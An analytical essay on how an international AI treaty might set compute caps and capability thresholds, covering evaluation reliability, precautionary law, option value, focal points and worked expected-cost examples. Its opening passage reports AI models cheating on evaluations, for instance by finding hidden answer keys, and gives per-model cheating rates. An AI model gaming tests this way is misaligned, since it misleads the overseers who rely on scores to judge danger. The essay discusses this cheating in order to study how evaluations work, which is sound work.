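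METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the first two estimates were wide, at 5 to 40 hours and 13 to 11,400 hours. The model would exceed a hypothetical 48-hour cap under the second and third methods but not under the first.

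There are good arguments for more than one of these methods. A model that finds the answer key has not shown that it can do the task. But finding a hidden file is a useful skill for an attacker, and no rule stops an attacker from exploiting bugs in a real target. The choice of scoring method also affects some developers more than others. In *CheatBench*, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating ranged from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. Countries whose companies make the models that cheat most would have an interest in which method is chosen.

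METR didn't regard any of its three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. That was a sensible judgment for an adviser, but a similar judgment would be an awkward basis for accusing a country of violating a treaty, because the country could point out that the agreed test had failed.

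Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model sees and remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. Astra's best score was 62.7 percent in the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Its best score was 99.9 percent in a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning, since Astra scored 96.7 percent in the second harness even with its reasoning setting at "none".

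OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than the official score suggested, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra show a similar pattern. Comparing scores from different harnesses can also make progress look faster than it is. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9 percent for Astra and 7.8 percent for Sol, used scores from two different harnesses.

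ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the other to measure what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A ban on dangerous systems should use the second approach, because an attacker will use whatever works best. Every result would then be only a lower bound on what the model can do. A month after a model tests below the threshold, somebody could publish a better harness that takes it over the threshold without further training.

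### A disputed threshold at Anthropic

An important recent example concerns AI's contribution to AI research. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic, and published its findings on November 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's earlier figure was 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

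Suppose an agreement required a halt once a developer's progress had doubled in speed. An estimate of 1.9 falls just short, but the interval includes 2, so the cautious rule would require a halt and a rule that required proof would not. If the halt applied only to acceleration caused by AI, the estimate would drop to roughly 1.7, because METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. METR also warns that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement.

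Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed it, based on the report and the policy (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Outsiders can't easily check her reading because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Access for groups like METR still depends on company policy, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

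Before accepting a rival's test results under a treaty, a government would want stronger guarantees than current evaluations provide. METR had 10 business days of access to test Claude Opus 5.5, and it states that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies (METR, 2026). When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions at OpenAI's request.

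Testing may become harder as models improve. METR's long tasks are expensive to try out on people, and METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January collection that take eight hours or more. It estimated the times for the rest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

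### When test ability does not become harm

Even an accurate score can be a poor guide to what people will do with a model. The best direct evidence is a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Language models had scored well on written biology tests, raising fears that they could teach beginners to make a virus. Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use language models and the internet, and the rest only the internet.

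In the group with language models, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the other group. That is about four people against five, too few to show a difference. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with novices being anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed with a language model to more than two and a half times as likely.

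The trial shows that models with high scores on written tests did not make beginners competent in the laboratory in the summer of 2025. It provides little evidence about trained biologists, who may need help with different steps, or about the models of late 2026, which are much more capable. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with these newer models. A trial like this takes months, so if a treaty required one before its parties could act, the results would usually apply to models that developers had already replaced.

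Research on AI itself shows a similar gap between tests and practice. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons based on benchmarks greatly overstate the length of tasks that AI can complete inside companies, because benchmarks favor tidy tasks with clear answers. METR's latest tests support part of his argument. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful. But in OpenAI's figures for real work, the estimated success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, from 23 to 46 percent. This gap is a reason to measure practical ability, and it may not last long enough to justify a higher limit.

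### Limits stated as a probability of harm

A risk threshold limits the probability of an outcome of a given severity, so the agreement doesn't have to specify a task. For example, an agreement might forbid any system that creates more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a million people. The same limit could apply to biology, hacking and loss of control, and governments could compare it with the risks they accept from dams or nuclear reactors.

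The risk is hard to calculate because it depends partly on how many groups attempt such an attack, which a regulator cannot learn by testing the model. Suppose 50 groups try each year, and a new model raises each group's chance of success from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. The annual risk is then about 1 in 2,000, five times the limit. If only five groups try, the risk is 1 in 20,000 and the same model is legal.

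Direct observation also cannot show that a yearly risk of catastrophe is below a limit such as 1 in 10,000. Showing with 95 percent confidence that an event happens less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials in which it never happens. A laboratory can run that many trials for a small, repeatable failure, such as a model ignoring an order to stop, but for a yearly risk they would take 30,000 years. The estimate therefore has to come from a model of the threat and from expert judgment, and a developer who wants to stay below the limit can choose optimistic assumptions.

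Risk thresholds are more useful for deciding where to set a capability threshold, which is roughly what *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends. In the example with 50 groups, an annual limit of 1 in 10,000 means that each group's chance of success must stay below 1 in 500,000, so the model may at most double the original chance of 1 in a million. Researchers can at least try to measure a doubling in a controlled trial, but an interval as wide as the one in Hong and colleagues' trial, from 0.74 to 2.62, would not show whether a doubling had occurred.

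### Letting compute decide what to test

Most of these tests are too slow and expensive to apply to every model, so a combined design still uses compute to select which models to test, then bases restrictions on the developer on the test results. For example, a developer planning a training run above 10^25 FLOP would notify a regulator in advance. The regulator would test checkpoints during the run and the finished model afterwards, and would stop the training or forbid release if the model crossed a capability threshold.

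Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods), even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months. If methods stayed the same, a run that grew from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP would stop for tests at 4 × 10^24, 1.6 × 10^25 and 6.4 × 10^25. The intervals limit how far a model can improve between tests, but they don't guarantee smooth improvement.

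The advantage of a combined design over a plain compute cap depends on the quality of the test. In a hypothetical case, developers plan 50 systems. Ten are dangerous and have a true success rate of 60 percent on the agreed tasks, while 40 are harmless and have a rate of 40 percent. Eight of the dangerous systems and 30 of the harmless ones exceed the compute threshold. A plain cap would forbid all 38, with 30 false alarms and two misses. If the regulator instead gives those 38 systems a 20-task test and bans any that succeed on 10 or more tasks, it can expect about seven false alarms and three misses.

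If one more miss is unacceptable, the regulator can use the cautious rule, which bans any system unless the test rules out danger. This brings the misses back to two but raises the false alarms to about 26, which is hardly better than the cap. With 100 tasks, the cautious rule produces about 11 false alarms and still only two misses. A country that wants to replace a compute cap with tests therefore has to pay for good tests first and accept the risk of theft before they are finished.

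*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) calls for the ability to halt large training runs worldwide, but rejects capability tests as the main basis for halting them. Tests can only look for dangers that somebody has thought of, whereas a compute limit also stops systems that would fail in unforeseen ways. The paper would instead use tests to adjust the compute limit. An expert panel could lower the limit when a new model reached a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models needed. The panel would leave a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

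Using tests this way tolerates measurement error better than a ban based on a score, because the panel only has to compare models with one another. A harness that understates all of them equally would have little effect on the comparison. But harnesses and rules about cheating affect some models more than others, so the panel would still have to test old and new models under the same conditions and check whether the ranking stays the same when the method changes.

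## Arguments for and against binding before the link is proved

Negotiators cannot yet tell from compute figures or test scores where serious harm begins, so any cap that states adopt soon will need a justification other than proof. Supporters can offer at least four: precaution, the value of waiting, the need for a common line, and a comparison with driving through fog. These have different weaknesses, some of which affect how a treaty should be worded.

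### Precaution

The argument from precaution has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems trained with enough compute might cause serious and irreversible harm.
2. Nobody can prove where the danger point lies until somebody has passed it.
3. When harm may be serious or irreversible, lack of proof is a bad reason to postpone a cost-effective measure.
4. A compute cap is a cost-effective measure.
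5. So states should not wait for proof before they agree on a cap.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). The strong form of the principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk, and it requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein argues that it "leads in no direction at all", because regulating and doing nothing both create risks. For example, a cap might delay a model that would have helped chemists find a new antibiotic. Patients would die in the meantime, which is also an irreversible harm. A government that applied the strong principle consistently would have to forbid both the training run and the cap. An article from the Hoover Institution, a free-market think tank, similarly argues that regulators have caused deaths by considering the risks of new products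 but not the benefits.

This objection defeats the strong principle, but the argument above depends on a weaker one. Sunstein accepts that it makes sense to spend money on preventing a small chance of complete disaster, as governments do against terrorism. The remaining dispute is over the fourth premise, that a cap is cost-effective, which requires weighing the damage a cap would prevent against the losses from its false alarms.

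### Precaution in law

The third premise closely follows Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a different version in its *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement)* (1994), which covers measures against pests, diseases and unsafe food. A country normally may not keep such a measure without sufficient scientific evidence, but when the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 lets it act provisionally on the information it has. For example, officials who find foreign insects in a shipment can stop it before test results arrive.

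| | Rio Principle 15 | SPS Agreement, Article 5.7 and related rules |
|---|---|---|
| Level of harm | A threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment | No minimum; a country chooses its own level of protection |
| Evidence | Full scientific certainty is unnecessary | Too little for a normal risk assessment, but the country must use the pertinent information available |
| Proportionality | Measures must be cost-effective, and states act according to their capabilities | The measure may not restrict trade more than the chosen level of protection requires |
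| Review | No duty | The country must seek the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable time |
| Legal force | A declaration, not binding in itself | A binding treaty with a procedure for disputes |

Neither text applies to AI training runs, but a treaty could borrow from both. A clause modeled only on Rio would require supporters of a cap to show that the possible harm is serious or irreversible, but the cap could then stay in place forever without review. A clause modeled only on the WTO rule would require the parties to keep reviewing the cap, but it would set no minimum level of harm, so a country could use it to justify a cap aimed at minor harms or at a rival's industry.

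The WTO's proportionality test would be the hardest for a cap to pass. A measure fails it if another reasonably available measure gives the same protection and restricts trade significantly less. Opponents would say that a trigger followed by good tests is such a measure. Supporters would have to show that tests on a finished model come too late. That is true for theft and for harm during training, but less clearly so for misuse by customers.

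A duty to do research also raises the question of what happens when nobody does it. Lang (2008), in *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement*, argues that if a country legitimately takes a provisional measure and then refuses to investigate further, the refusal is a violation but the measure is not. If an AI treaty followed this view, a cap would stay in force even if the parties neglected the research, so a provisional limit could become permanent. The treaty could instead end the cap on a fixed date unless the parties renewed it, but then a country that disliked the cap could obstruct the research and wait for the cap to expire.

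Evidence that once seemed sufficient can also become insufficient. In the dispute over Europe's ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that new findings can cast doubt on earlier conclusions and so permit provisional measures again. An AI treaty would need a similar rule, because a new training method could invalidate an assessment that was sound a year earlier.

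### Waiting while researchers learn

A duty to seek information is useful only if there is something to learn by waiting. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed such cases in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Suppose a developer wants to build on wilderness, and nobody knows yet how much future generations will value it. If the owner preserves it now, somebody can still build on it later, but nobody can restore it after that. Preserving it therefore has extra value, because the owner can use what people learn in the meantime. Arrow and Fisher concluded that efficient policy will generally restrict activities like this to some extent.

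Economists call this extra value quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only if there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. For AI, the argument is that states should impose a cap first and reconsider it later, because they can lift a cap but cannot undo a catastrophe, and researchers may learn more about the danger point in the meantime.

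An invented example shows how this works. A government must decide whether to allow a class of very large models. If the models are harmless, they will bring $100 billion of benefits in each of the next two five-year periods. There is a 10 percent chance that they are dangerous, in which case they will bring no benefits and do $1 trillion of damage. The expected value of allowing them now, in billions of dollars, is

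0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 80.

This is positive, so a government that ignored the chance to learn would allow the models. Suppose five years of research would show for certain whether the models are dangerous. A government that waits loses the first five years of benefits but then allows the models only if they are harmless. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 100, or $90 billion, which is more than going ahead is worth.

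The result depends on how likely the research is to succeed. If it fails, the government will keep the cap, because allowing the models for the second period alone has an expected value of minus $10 billion. Waiting is therefore worth $90 billion multiplied by the probability that the research settles the question, and that probability has to exceed 89 percent for waiting to be the better choice. If the possible damage is $1.7 trillion, the probability only has to exceed 11 percent. Above $1.8 trillion, allowing the models has a negative expected value, so waiting is better even if nobody learns anything. The argument should therefore mainly interest people who think that going ahead is slightly better than a permanent ban, since those who expect a catastrophe would favor the cap without it.

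Critics can reply that states may never lift a cap even if they are able to. The officials who enforce it will have careers that depend on it, and countries whose companies are behind will enjoy holding the leaders back. Bommasani and colleagues warn that early governance decisions can lock in a path for a long time, citing the early internet as an example. In the calculation above, suppose the research proves the models harmless but there is only a 50 percent chance the parties then lift the cap. Waiting is now worth $45 billion, and going ahead is clearly better. The OECD adds that a policy's costs can also be irreversible, because some equipment has only one use. A long cap could leave companies with data centers they cannot use for anything else, and research teams would break up.

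Doing nothing also creates habits and interests that are hard to reverse. Without a cap, companies invest as if there will never be one, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for download. An expiry date would also make a cap easier to end, because the cap would lapse unless its supporters won a vote to keep it.

Researchers might not learn much under a cap, because nobody could train the systems it forbids. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* suggests an indirect way to learn about them. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If a halt stopped methods and data from improving, the paper argues, researchers could perhaps use scaling laws to predict what a given amount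 of compute would produce. But that would require strict controls on AI research as well as on compute. MIRI's draft agreement includes both. Under a treaty with only a compute cap, methods could keep improving, and forecasts would be about as unreliable as before.

### A line that everyone can see

Governments might also want a cap to help them coordinate. Suppose each government would stop at a limit if it expected the others to stop there too, and would prefer any of several limits to no agreement. Because the evidence does not show which limit to choose, they need a number that stands out, so that each can expect the others to choose it.

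The economist Thomas Schelling called such a solution a focal point. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The main advantage of each answer was that people expected others to think of it. Schelling applied the same idea to limits in war. Two armies can keep to a rule of "no gas" more easily than to a rule of "some gas", because the second leads to arguments about how much, where and against whom.

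Round numbers have this advantage in AI. A government that proposed a cap of 10^25 FLOP would face fewer questions about the exact figure than if it proposed 1.3 × 10^25, and small exceptions would be harder to defend. But there are too many obvious candidates. The European and American thresholds are both round, and the size of the largest existing training run is another. A cap of zero, the equivalent of "no gas", would ban machine learning altogether. Each country could still argue for whichever number suited its own companies.

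A limit set in the wrong place may be worse than no limit if it makes people feel safe. In a public consultation run by Schuett and colleagues, one participant warned that a compute threshold set too high would miss harmful models and become "a decorative measure". Governments might stop examining models below the threshold, and developers would have a reason to train just under it and improve the model by other means. In the accompanying survey, experts generally agreed that thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

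A treaty can address part of this problem by stating that models below the cap are not presumed safe and by keeping some duties for their developers. MIRI, for example, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require developers to declare any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, get approval in advance and accept monitoring. That would prevent officials from treating every model below the cap as safe. It would not help if the cap were much too high. If training runs became dangerous at 10^25 FLOP and every country complied with a cap of 10^26, the agreement would still permit runs that could cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

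States can therefore use Schelling's reasoning to choose among limits that are already low enough, but not to work out which limits are low enough. A limit chosen this way is also harder to revise. States keep to a focal point partly because nobody expects it to move, and after they have moved it once, they have less reason to expect the new number to last.

### Driving through fog

MIRI gives the most direct argument for setting a cap far below the suspected danger point. A driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead, but has almost no idea how far away it is, should slam on the brakes. MIRI argues that, similarly, nobody can reliably predict how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence or another unacceptably dangerous system, so the world should stop well short of the largest models it already has.

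MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP is below the roughly 4 × 10^24 used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025. A training run at the cap would cost about $1 million. MIRI does not claim that models above the cap are dangerous, and it believes that the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in the sense that concerns it. It describes the cap as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to build superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins. The cap is set low partly to allow for better methods by then, because MIRI expected an agreement to take one or two years to reach. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then after two years 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took 9 × 10^24 at the start, which is more than DeepSeek-R1 used.

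The comparison to a driver approaching a cliff assumes that the driver knows the cliff is there, and many opponents of a cap deny that anyone knows this about AI. Superintelligence may need ideas that no amount of compute can replace, or the danger may grow gradually and give warning. Stopping for every possible danger would prevent all progress. The comparison also understates the loss from stopping. A driver who brakes loses a few minutes, while a world that stops training large models may lose years of medical and scientific progress. MIRI acknowledges that a cap set too low would sacrifice a huge amount of value.

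Supporters of an emergency stop do not need to be certain that there is a point beyond which nobody can recover. A driver would stop for even a 10 percent chance of a cliff within the next mile. MIRI argues that the chance is substantial because developers had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and because AI seemed to be speeding up AI research inside companies. Both trends have continued since then, and OpenAI has placed a model at its Critical cyber level. But this evidence shows that AI is becoming more dangerous in general. It does not show that there is a point of no return, which the argument for an emergency stop depends on.

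MIRI's answer to the concern about lost benefits is stronger. People could keep using models trained before the agreement, even those above the cap, and could improve them with up to 10^23 FLOP of further training. The agreement would also leave room for exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, so the world would mainly lose future improvements. However, some countries would lose more than others. The United States and China would keep their existing large models, while a country without one could not legally train its own. That country might want compensation, or access to the existing models, before it signed.

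Drivers in ordinary fog usually slow down until they can stop within the distance they can see. The AI equivalent would be to test a model after each set increase in compute, as Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy required. This is safer than the present pace and less disruptive than a halt, but it works only if the tests reveal the danger at least one step in advance. MIRI does not trust the tests to do this, and says that a dangerous system may be impossible to contain by the time anyone can test it. Someone with more confidence in the tests could accept the comparison with fog and still prefer a series of triggers to a cap.

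### What experts thought in 2024

The largest body of expert opinion on thresholds comes from a survey by Schuett and colleagues, which Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative hosts. In September and October 2024, they invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other researchers to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part.

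| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify whether a system exceeds a threshold | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should account for uncertainties | 1.38 |
| Compute thresholds alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
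| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need closer examination | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Respondents disagreed more about whether to use training compute at all than about any other statement. People from companies tended to oppose using compute to choose systems for closer examination, with an average of −0.17, while everyone else tended to support it, with an average of 0.79. The published averages are all multiples of one twelfth for the private sector and one thirty-third for everyone else, which suggests that the gap comes from comparing only about 12 people with 33.

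Of the 45 participants in the public consultation, 26 wanted to combine compute thresholds with other kinds of threshold, three thought compute thresholds were enough on their own, and four strongly opposed them.

These results are evidence against using a compute cap to define which systems are unacceptable. They are weaker evidence against a precautionary cap, whose supporters do not claim to know that every system above it is dangerous. The survey covered whether crossing a compute threshold should lead to notices and further assessment, but not whether it should halt a training run. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that it also did not cover whether thresholds are a good idea. The survey took place two years ago, before most of the evidence that now worries governments. A new survey would be more useful if experts were asked which compute cap they would accept in a binding agreement,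 and what evidence would make them raise or lower it.

### A process for reaching consensus

Surveys record disagreement but don't resolve it. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, organize an effort to find out what researchers can agree on. One of his two examples is threshold design. Researchers could compare possible measures, including combinations of compute and test results, and agree on how to choose between accurate measures and ones that are easy to collect.

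Bommasani's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organizations nominate experts, a bureau selects the authors, and the authors discuss the evidence until they reach reasoned agreement, without voting. Where they cannot agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities. Governments then review the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science. For NeurIPS, he suggests starting with a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys before and after the conference.

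Bommasani expects colleagues to object that AI researchers are too divided. He replies that climate scientists were too, and that people who disagree about the risks can still agree on how to measure them. That seems right for questions such as which tests are reliable, but less so for where the danger point lies. He reports a criticism that the IPCC's search for consensus can lead authors to play down extreme outcomes, and he notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. Those are also the risks that a cap is supposed to prevent. The conference also depends heavily on money from AI companies, although he thinks conflict-of-interest rules could manage the problem.

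Speed may be a greater obstacle, because the IPCC publishes a full assessment only about every five years. At the same threefold yearly rate, the compute needed for a given ability would fall 243-fold in that time, so a consensus on a particular number would be out of date long before the next report. A yearly process would be better, and Bommasani's working group would meet throughout the year. Since he wrote the proposal, the United Nations has created a scientific panel on AI, inspired partly by the IPCC. Either body could tell negotiators how uncertain the danger point is, but governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept and how much benefit to give up.

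## Choosing the number under uncertainty

Governments that want a cap can choose its number in five steps:

1. State how likely the danger point is to lie at each level of training compute.
2. Put a price on a miss, and on the benefits that a tighter limit gives up.
3. Find the limit with the lowest expected cost.
4. Correct it for the time the agreement will take and for what inspectors can detect.
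5. Round it.

The procedure still relies on guesses, but it makes them visible, so governments can argue about the guesses instead of the number.

Negotiators first have to agree on what counts as dangerous, because a broader definition means that danger begins at a smaller training run. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) includes systems that could cause a catastrophe directly, systems that could substantially help someone build such a system, and systems that someone could modify to do either. Producing any of these probably takes a much smaller training run than producing a superintelligence.

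Barnett, who works at MIRI, also gives a reason to treat missing a dangerous model as a serious error. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running the finished model takes only a few, so a country that deleted a dangerous model could hardly prove to its rivals that no copy was left.

### The limit with the lowest expected cost

Every figure in this example is invented. The negotiators describe their uncertainty about the danger point with a normal distribution (a bell curve) over powers of ten, centered on 10^26 FLOP with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. This gives about a two-thirds chance that the danger point lies between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, and a 2.3 percent chance that it lies below 10^24. The largest feasible training run is 10^28 FLOP. Each order of magnitude the limit is set below that costs $1 trillion in lost benefits, and setting the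 limit above the danger point costs $20 trillion.

If developers train right up to the limit, a limit of 10^*L* FLOP has an expected cost, in trillions of dollars, of

(28 − *L*) + 20 × *P*(danger point below 10^*L*).

| Limit | Lost benefits | Chance of a miss | Expected damage | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 (no limit in practice) | 0 | 97.7% | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| 10^27 | 1 | 84.1% | 16.8 | 17.8 |
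| 10^26 | 2 | 50.0% | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| 10^25 | 3 | 15.9% | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| 10^24 | 4 | 2.3% | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 10^23 | 5 | 0.1% | 0.03 | 5.0 |

The best limit is about 10^24 (the exact minimum is at 10^23.96). Tightening the limit by another factor of ten costs $1 trillion, and avoiding a miss saves $20 trillion, so tightening pays only if it removes at least 5 percentage points of risk. Tightening from 10^25 to 10^24 removes 13.6 points, but going on to 10^23 removes only another 2.1.

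The resulting limit of 10^24 is a hundredth of the best estimate of the danger point, which leaves a large safety margin. A limit set at the best estimate would have an even chance of being too high. Setting the limit too high is also more expensive than setting it too low. At these prices, raising it tenfold would add $1.7 trillion to the expected cost, while lowering it tenfold would add $0.6 trillion.

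### When more uncertainty argues for a looser limit

Supporters of strict limits often argue that the limit should be low because nobody knows where the danger lies. Whether that follows depends on how much a miss costs. The next table repeats the calculation with a wider spread and a miss that costs only $5 trillion.

| Cost of a miss | Spread, in orders of magnitude | Best limit | Expected cost at that limit | Expected cost without a limit |
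|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10^24.0 | 4.5 | 19.5 |
| 20 | 2 | 10^22.7 | 6.3 | 16.8 |
| 5 | 1 | 10^24.8 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 2 | None | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Doubling the spread lowers the best limit to about a twentieth if a miss costs $20 trillion, but removes the case for any limit if a miss costs $5 trillion.

A wider spread makes very low danger points more likely, which favors a stricter limit. But it also means that each order of magnitude of tightening near the middle removes less risk. If a miss costs $5 trillion, each order of magnitude of tightening has to remove 20 percentage points of risk to pay for itself. With a spread of two orders of magnitude, it removes at most 19.7 points, when centered on 10^26.

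Even with the higher weight on a miss, more uncertainty lowers the best limit only up to a point. The best limit falls to about 10^21.2 as the spread approaches five orders of magnitude, then starts to rise. With a spread of about eight orders of magnitude, no limit is worth having. Uncertainty therefore favors strictness only if the harm from a miss is very large compared with the benefits given up, as most supporters of a cap believe.

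People who fear extinction would consider $20 trillion far too low a cost for a miss. If a miss costs a hundred times as much, the best limit falls from 10^24 to 10^22.3 with the narrower spread, and from 10^22.7 to 10^19.1 with the wider one. The last figure is absurd, because GPT-2 took more than a hundred times as much compute and was harmless. It arises because a bell curve never reaches zero, so if a miss costs enough, even a tiny probability at the low end determines the result. Negotiators who assign a very high cost to a miss therefore need to argue mainly about the low end of the distribution, and to use what they know about existing models to cut it off.

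### Correcting for delay

The calculation gives the best limit for the methods available when the negotiators make it. Better methods will have lowered the danger point by the time the agreement takes effect. If they lower it by a factor of three each year and the agreement takes two years, the danger point falls by a factor of nine. The best limit falls by the same factor, from 10^24 to about 10^23.

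Barnett cites estimates of this rate ranging from threefold to 60-fold a year. At the highest rate, the danger point would fall 3,600-fold in two years, bringing the best limit down to about 10^20.4. A single H100, at the speed MIRI assumes, could perform that much computation in three days. No treaty could enforce such a limit, so a government that believes the high estimates also needs restrictions on research, or a much quicker agreement.

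A safety margin also shrinks after the agreement begins, as research reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. If that requirement falls threefold a year, a hundredfold margin lasts about four years unless the parties lower the limit or stop the research. If it falls 60-fold a year, the margin lasts just over one year.

### Correcting for weak monitoring

A limit reduces risk only to the extent that people obey it or inspectors catch those who don't. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably find data centers with the computing power of at least 10,000 H100 chips. Centers that large draw about 10 megawatts and need distinctive cooling equipment. With the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and with 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-meter container.

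The 10,000 figure rests on a single test, in which a program searching satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten warn that nobody can rule out a data center of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a country deliberately hides it.

At the speed MIRI assumes, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about four months. Suppose there is an even chance that somebody secretly trains a model with 10^25 FLOP regardless of the treaty's limit. Part of the risk then remains however low the limit is, so tightening it achieves less for the same burden. In the first example, this raises the best limit only from 10^24 to 10^24.3. If secret training is 90 percent likely, the best limit is 10^25, because a lower one would mostly restrict the countries that comply. Weak monitoring is therefore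 a fairly poor argument for a high limit unless cheating is close to certain.

However, the limit must be high enough to monitor. According to Barnett, training limits work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and if models below the limit stay harmless. If one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model, both conditions would fail. Negotiators should therefore disregard the possibility that models become dangerous at so little compute when they set the limit, since no compute limit can protect against it.

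### What rounding costs

With both corrections (two years at a threefold rate, and an even chance of secret training up to 10^25), the example gives a limit of about 2.4 × 10^23. Negotiators would probably round this to 10^23, since round numbers are easier to agree on and defend.

Rounding a limit to the nearest power of ten can move it by a factor of up to 3.2, the square root of ten. That equals about one year of progress in methods if they improve threefold a year, and less than four months if they improve 60-fold a year.

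In the first example, raising the limit by that much adds about $0.3 trillion to the expected cost, and lowering it adds about $0.2 trillion. The error is small compared with the uncertainty about the danger point or the rate of progress. When the choice is close, rounding down is cheaper.

The political effects may be larger, because rounding can determine whose models are legal. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If a calculation gave a limit of 3.1 × 10^24, another run of that size would be legal, but rounding the limit to 10^24 would make it illegal. Parties that want more precision could also allow limits of 3 times a power of ten, such as 3 × 10^23. Rounding would then move a limit by a factor of at most about 1.8, equivalent to roughly six months at the threefold annual rate.

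### MIRI's four numbers

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets four limits, and its numbers are the best explained of any proposal.

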